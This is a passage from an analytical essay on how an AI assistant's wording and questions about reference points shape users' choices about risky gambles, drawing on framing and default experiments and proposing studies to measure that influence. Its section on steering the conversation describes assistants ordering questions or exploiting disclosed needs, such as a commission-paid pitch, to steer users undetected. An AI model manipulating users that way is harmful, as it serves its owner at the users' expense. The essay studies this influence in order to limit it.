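Showing several frames comes closest to the procedure that the researchers used to measure considered choices, but the display alone may not be enough. Even when students saw two conflicting answers side by side and had to say whether the conflict made sense, they made the answers consistent less than half the time. In earlier experiments that combined "lives saved" and "lives lost" wording, the share of people choosing each option fell between the shares under each wording alone. People may have weighed both sides, or some may have followed one half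 of the description and some the other.

### An experiment that would rank them

In a direct comparison, researchers would randomly assign each user to one of the five descriptions and record what they chose. Users would then see the other four descriptions in random order, answer a few questions to confirm that they understood the amounts, and have a chance to change their choice. The assistant would use the same neutral words to ask about both consistent and inconsistent answers. The main result would be the percentage of people, for each initial description, whose first choice matched their final one.

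People may stick to their first answer out of habit, which would make every default look good. To detect this, the researchers could compare the groups' final choices. Suppose 35% of users accept the gamble after reading the status-quo description and 55% accept it after reading totals. If both groups end up near 50% after seeing everything, the first description no longer matters much, and the totals came closer to the considered answer. If the groups stay at 35% and 55%, their considered choices still depend on which description they read first. The researchers would then have no common standard for ranking the two descriptions, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would expect.

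Some of the gambles would have to be bad, so that a description couldn't do well just by encouraging risk. Some participants would need to expect more money than they had, since the status quo and the expectation are otherwise the same. Some participants would need to face a real series of gambles, to test the portfolio view fairly. The researchers could pay participants several weeks in advance so that they felt they were losing their own money. They would also need to recruit people with real decisions to make, because caution about $20 may not predict caution about $2,000.

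A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether people stood by their final choices. Asking them again once they knew the result would address Nagaraj's concern about later regret, but BIT's taxi problem shows how strongly a bad result can affect judgments of a sensible decision. The researchers would therefore have to ask winners and losers separately, and treat a choice as well endorsed only if most of the losers also stood by it.

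The study would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between match rates of 70% and 75% for two descriptions, at the usual 5% significance level. If 35% dropped out, as they did with BIT's reflective chatbot, each group would have to start with about 1,900 people, or roughly 9,600 across all five. The researchers would also have to check whether the people who left differed between groups, since a description that drove away confused users would otherwise seem to produce better choices.

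## Whether asking the user only moves the framing problem

Letting each user choose the reference point seems to spare a developer from having to rank the five descriptions. But the assistant still has to put the question into words, and critics can object that the words have the same influence as before, only earlier in the conversation. The argument runs as follows:

1. When an assistant describes a gamble, it usually sets a reference point, and the reference point can change what the user decides.
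2. To avoid this, the assistant asks the user to supply the reference point.
3. That question has a wording of its own. It often also has a menu, an order, and a default that applies if the user doesn't answer.
4. These features affect which reference point the user gives.
5. The assistant therefore still influences the decision.
6. Asking the user how to word the question wouldn't help, because that question would have a wording, a menu, an order and a default too.

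Philosophers call an argument of this form a regress, because each solution brings back the problem it was meant to solve.

An assistant that doesn't ask the user for a reference point still has to describe the gamble somehow, so not asking doesn't avoid the framing problem. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the similar example of an image generator that is asked for a robot relaxing under a tree and has to guess the kind of tree if it doesn't ask. The useful comparison is therefore between how a question would influence the user and how a guess would.

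### How much depends on the answer

With a lambda of 2.25, the user with $50,000 declines only if their reference point is between $48,800 and $51,200, so choosing a reference point can amount to choosing the answer. To find those limits, let *r* be the reference point. If *r* is between $48,000 and $50,000, the gamble's score minus the score for declining is

500 − 0.625(*r* − 48,000),

which falls to zero at $48,800. If *r* is between $50,000 and $53,000, the difference is

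−750 + 0.625(*r* − 50,000),

which rises to zero at $51,200.

An assistant that favoured the gamble could therefore ask "how much do you need by June?", and one that opposed it could ask "how much do you have now?" Even an example in the question might sway the user's choice. A user with no firm target might decline the gamble after agreeing to "a target, such as $51,000", but accept it after agreeing to "a target, such as $51,500".

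The range in which the user declines depends on how loss averse they are:

| Lambda | The user declines if the reference point is between |
|---|---|
| 1.54 | $49,852 and $50,148 |
| 2.0 | $49,000 and $51,000 |
| 2.25 | $48,800 and $51,200 |
| 3.0 | $48,500 and $51,500 |

The wording of the question matters only if it moves the answer across one of these boundaries. Suppose a user says $49,500 in reply to one wording and $50,500 in reply to another. They decline both times if their lambda is 2.25 and accept both times if it is 1.54. Near a boundary, the two options have almost the same score, so a small push across it leaves the user with an option they value almost as much as the other. At $51,300, for example, the gamble scores only about 60 points higher.

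### Choosing how often to see the results

No experiment has measured how a default affects the reference point people choose for a gamble, but one investment experiment tested defaults on related settings. In *Causes, Consequences, and Cures of Myopic Loss Aversion* (2009), Fellner-Röhling and Sutter studied two settings that affect how often people judge a risky investment: how far ahead they invest (the investment horizon) and how often they see their results. These settings are only analogues of a reference point, because they determine how often someone compares a result with a starting level, not what that level is.

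People invested more when they had a longer horizon or less frequent feedback, and the two settings contributed almost equally to the increase. But when people could choose, on average they preferred the settings that went with lower investment, a shorter horizon and more frequent feedback.

The researchers then made a long horizon or infrequent feedback the default, relying on people's tendency to keep defaults. Investment rose, which suggests that some people kept settings they would not have picked. If a developer asked users which reference point they wanted but ticked one box in advance, the answers might partly reflect the developer's choice.

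Fellner-Röhling and Sutter considered the long-horizon and infrequent-feedback defaults successful because they increased investment. That helped people only if they had been investing too little by their own standards, but people given a free choice tended to prefer the opposite settings. Beshears and colleagues later found that less frequent feedback didn't increase investment when returns were more realistic, so the increase may not carry over to ordinary savings.

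An assistant could leave every box empty and require an answer. This would remove the default, but the menu's wording and order would remain.

### What a question suggests

A question can also influence a user who would give the same answer however the assistant worded it. People often learn something from a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". One explanation is that "75% lean" suggests that most minced beef is less lean. If so, a listener who rates it more highly is making a sensible inference.

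In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment on how speakers choose their words. People rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that came up more often than they would have expected, so their wording revealed their reference point.

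A speaker's wording can also reveal which option they prefer. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the two programmes in the disease problem, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

A committee member could learn something from this. Suppose they thought at first that the speaker was equally likely to prefer either programme. After hearing "saved", the probability that the speaker prefers the certain option is

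0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63%.

After hearing "die", it is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. A committee that trusts the speaker's judgment has some reason to follow the hint.

The same could happen when an assistant asks, "What is the most you could bear to lose?" The user may infer that the assistant considers the gamble dangerous. They might reply that they still measure gains and losses from $50,000, but feel more cautious. The inference would be reasonable if the assistant's wording reflected a judgment about this gamble, but mistaken if the assistant asked everyone the same question. In that case, the assistant can correct it by adding, "I ask this about every investment."

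Sher and McKenzie called their evidence on risky choices preliminary. Most speakers described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whichever programme they preferred, so only their description of the certain option hinted at their preference. The speakers were also human, and nobody has tested whether users read recommendations into an assistant's questions about reference points.

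### Can users say what they compare outcomes with?

Asking users for a reference point assumes that they can give a meaningful answer. Psychologists have tried several ways of predicting which frame a person will impose on a problem. The results of seven studies were generally encouraging for predicting the choices of groups but discouraging for predicting those of individuals. A developer might therefore learn that about a third of users measure from the status quo, but not be able to tell whether a particular user does.

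If users don't know what they compare outcomes with, they may work out an answer on the spot, and the question is then more likely to influence it. But an assistant doesn't always need to know what comparison the user was already making. A user who says "I'll compare everything with the deposit" may be deciding which reference point to use from now on, and can have good reasons for that decision even if they had never thought about reference points before.

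### How questions can steer a conversation

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) worked out how far an assistant could steer a user through its questions alone. In their model, the user starts out knowing nothing about the options. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user learns each group's average value and picks the best group, and this repeats until one option is left.

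Suppose a user would value four investments at 9, 7, 6 and 1. If the assistant asks "would you like the first, or something else?", the user compares 9 with the average of the other three, which is 4.7, and takes the first. If the assistant instead starts with the investment worth 7 or the one worth 6, the rest average 5.3 or 5.7, and the user again takes the one offered. The user ends up with whichever of the top three the assistant names first.

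This power has limits. Banchio and colleagues proved that the user's final option is always worth at least the average of all the options, which here is 5.75, so no series of questions could lead the user to the investment worth 1.

They also proved that the user never wishes they had picked a different group at an earlier step. But the user who took the investment worth 6 has no regrets only because they never saw that another was worth 9. So even if a developer surveys users and finds them satisfied, the assistant's questions may still have steered their choices.

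To steer users reliably, an assistant must also know their values. In the model, an assistant that follows a fixed plan without knowing them may get its owner almost none of the possible benefit. If it varies its recommendations at random, it can get at least 1/(*n* − 1) of that benefit on average, where *n* is the number of options, or at least one third with four investments.

Another of their results applies to menus of reference points. If users take a menu at face value and never leave, the assistant does best for its owner by showing only the option that the owner prefers. If users can tell how good the hidden options are on average and would leave to get them, hiding options never helps the owner. So a menu that offers "what you have now" and "what you expected" should also include "or name another figure", and the user needs to know enough to use that option.

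The model is theoretical, and real users usually know something about their options before the first question. Its main lesson is about the order of questions. Banchio repeated it in a column for Bocconi University, writing that by the time the user answers, someone has already decided "which questions to ask you, and in what order".

An assistant can also use the answers to steer the user. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a paper on shopping assistants, points out that an assistant can use what it learns about people's preferences to steer them towards a need they didn't have. If a user mentions a $52,000 deposit, an assistant paid on commission can use that in a sales pitch, such as "this could get you your home".

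### Is the influence weaker and easier to see?

The regress argument shows that questions have some influence, but not that they have as much as a reference point the assistant sets itself. A default answer to the question can change a decision through the reference point only if it changes the user's answer and the new answer changes the decision.

Suppose the default changes the answers of 60% of users, and a different reference point changes the decisions of 53%, the minimum implied by Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 pair of problems. If the two are independent, the default on the question changes

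0.6 × 0.53 ≈ 32%

of decisions, compared with 53% if the assistant sets the reference point directly. Asking the user how to word the question, with the same loss at that step, would reduce this to about 19%. The influence shrinks at each step, so the regress could go on forever without the influence staying the same.

The 60% is an assumption, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning. They also leave out the effect of any hint in the question about the assistant's opinion. If that effect is large, a badly worded question could influence the user more than a plain description would.

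Defenders of asking also say that it makes the influence easier to see. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on political bias, makes this point about users who tell a model which perspective to adopt, describing the resulting bias as "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can't see". In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concluded that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Users are more likely to do that once they know there is more than one reference point.

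But people who can see an influence don't necessarily resist it. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information in Consumer Contexts* (2023), Desiraju reviewed studies in which researchers told people about a default or its intended effect. Disclosure typically didn't weaken the default's influence. Visibility is therefore the weakest of the replies to the regress argument, though it helps in other ways, since a user can object to a question and an outside auditor can compare the questions that different users receive.

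A more basic response is that influence isn't always bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a language model's influence on people's views by comparing it with the influence of deliberative polling, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. By a similar standard, a question about reference points would be acceptable if it moved users towards what they would choose after careful deliberation. This answers the claim that any influence is a failure, but a developer would still have to find out which way each question moves users.

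### Asking before the offer arrives

An assistant could ask for the reference point before either it or the user knows the options. Suppose the user says in March that they need $52,000 for a deposit, and the gamble comes up in May. In March, the assistant couldn't have known that a figure above $51,200 would favour accepting, so it couldn't have worded the question to get one. The user also couldn't have chosen the figure to justify a gamble they already wanted to take.

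This reply resolves the concern about tailoring, the most worrying form of influence, but it doesn't remove a general bias in the questions. An assistant that always asks about targets and never about floors will lead many users to judge outcomes against an amount higher than what they have, even if it knows nothing about future offers. It should therefore ask about both, in an order chosen at random for each user.

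Someone who knows the stored figure can also design an offer to fit it. For example, an even chance to gain $2,000 or lose $1,900 is worth only $50 on average. Measured from $50,000, it scores about −1,140, and the user declines. Measured from $52,000, it scores about −4,390 against −4,500 for declining, so the user accepts a large risk for almost no average gain. To prevent this, an assistant should hide the reference point from sellers and check that the figure still matters to the user before relying on it.

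Sometimes the user already has an offer when the conversation starts, so the assistant can't ask about the user's needs in advance. It can still ask before it analyses the offer, but by then both of them know the numbers.

### Asking in more than one way

The assistant could also reword the question and see whether the answer changes, much like the test Ludwig and colleagues proposed for decisions. If the user says "$52,000, for the deposit" both when asked what they need and when asked what would disappoint them, the wording probably didn't produce the answer.

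Asking the user to think harder about a single question is not a good substitute for describing the choice in two ways. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave people one version of several framing problems and told half of them to justify their choices. Framing effects were just as common among those who gave reasons, and among those who said they enjoyed thinking. In a second study, everyone saw both versions. People who enjoyed thinking were just as affected by the framing of the first version they saw, but their answers were more consistent across the two. Thinking seems to help mainly when people have a second description to compare with the first.

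Asking the question again in different words will work better for some users than for others. It can also make an answer look more stable than it is, because people remember their first answer. The assistant also has to choose the second wording, so a critic can say that this only moves the framing problem again.

The boundaries calculated earlier limit how much the wording of the question matters. The assistant doesn't need the exact reference point, only to know whether the user's answers lead to the same decision. If every wording produces a figure between $49,000 and $51,000, a user with a lambda of 2.25 declines, and the assistant doesn't need to ask a third question. If the answers are $50,000 and $52,000, they lead to different decisions, and the assistant should tell the user so. An assistant will rarely know a user's lambda, but it can check whether the decision stays the same over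 a plausible range of values.

Rewording can thus show when the regress makes no difference to a decision. It can't say which answer is right when the answers conflict.

### Telling users who should choose differently

The reply with the best experimental support is to keep a default and explain whom it doesn't suit. Desiraju calls this a "reason default". In one online experiment, people put their $1 payment into a simulated 20-year savings account. They chose between two American retirement accounts, one taxed at the start and one at the end, after learning whether their tax rate would probably rise or fall. The expected change determined which account was likely to pay more.

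Some people saw an account already selected, with a recommendation. Others also saw an explanation, for example that many people expect lower taxes but that those who expect higher taxes should choose the other account. When the default was wrong for them, 68% of people who saw the explanation switched, compared with 48% of those who didn't. When the default was right, about as many people kept it with the explanation (80%) as without (75%).

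In a second experiment, the better option depended on real differences between people. Participants chose between two unlabelled quizzes for a small bonus. One was on English vocabulary and grammar and suited most people, while the other was about the television comedy *Parks and Recreation*.

| What people saw | Chose the comedy quiz | Average score of those who did | Average score of everyone |
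|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 53% | 4.03 | 4.35 |
| English quiz as the default | 15% | 3.71 | 4.45 |
| The same default, with an explanation | 20% | 7.62 | 5.17 |

The explanation raised the share choosing the comedy quiz by only five percentage points, but it changed who chose it. Without a default or an explanation, people had to guess, and about half of them took a quiz on which most did badly. This suggests that giving users a menu with nothing selected is not enough to respect them.

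For a risky choice, the assistant could say, "I'll compare the results with what you have now, which suits most people with no fixed target. If you tell me you need a particular sum by a certain date, I'll compare them with that sum instead." The user then has a reason to depart from the default and knows whether that reason applies to them.

In the experiments, the correct answer was the option that paid more. A reference point has something like a correct answer when the user would lose their home if they fell short of a certain amount. When the dispute is only about how a loss would feel, the assistant has no such fact to give, and saying what "suits most people" could push users towards the default. In the quiz experiment, the explanation also revealed the subject of the comedy quiz, so part of its benefit came from telling people what they were choosing. This reply therefore succeeds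 for practical needs, but it is unproven for feelings about gains and losses.

### Measuring the influence that remains

An experiment could compare the influence of asking with the influence of not asking. An assistant would describe the same gamble to everyone, for real money, and researchers would randomly assign people to one of these groups:

| Group | What the assistant does | What varies within the group |
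|---|---|---|
| Told | Sets the reference point itself | Present wealth or a target |
| Asked | Asks for a reference point, then uses the answer | Which of the two it suggests in the question |
| Asked early | Does the same a week before the offer | Which of the two it suggests in the question |
| Asked and ignored | Asks, then gives everyone the same list of totals | Which of the two it suggests in the question |

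The main result would be the gap in acceptance between the two versions within each group. If the gap were 20 percentage points among people the assistant told and nearly as large among those it asked, asking would only have moved the problem. If the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points among those it asked, the regress argument would be correct in theory but matter little in practice. A smaller gap among those asked early would support asking before the offer arrives. A gap in the group whose answers the assistant ignored would have to come from the question itself, through a hint or a figure that stayed in people's minds.

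The researchers would need about 780 people for each version, or roughly 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of telling a 20-point gap from a 10-point one at the usual 5% significance level. They could then explain, in half of the questions, who should choose a different reference point. This would require a larger sample, and some participants would need a real target with real consequences so the researchers could check whether the explanation led the right people to change the default.
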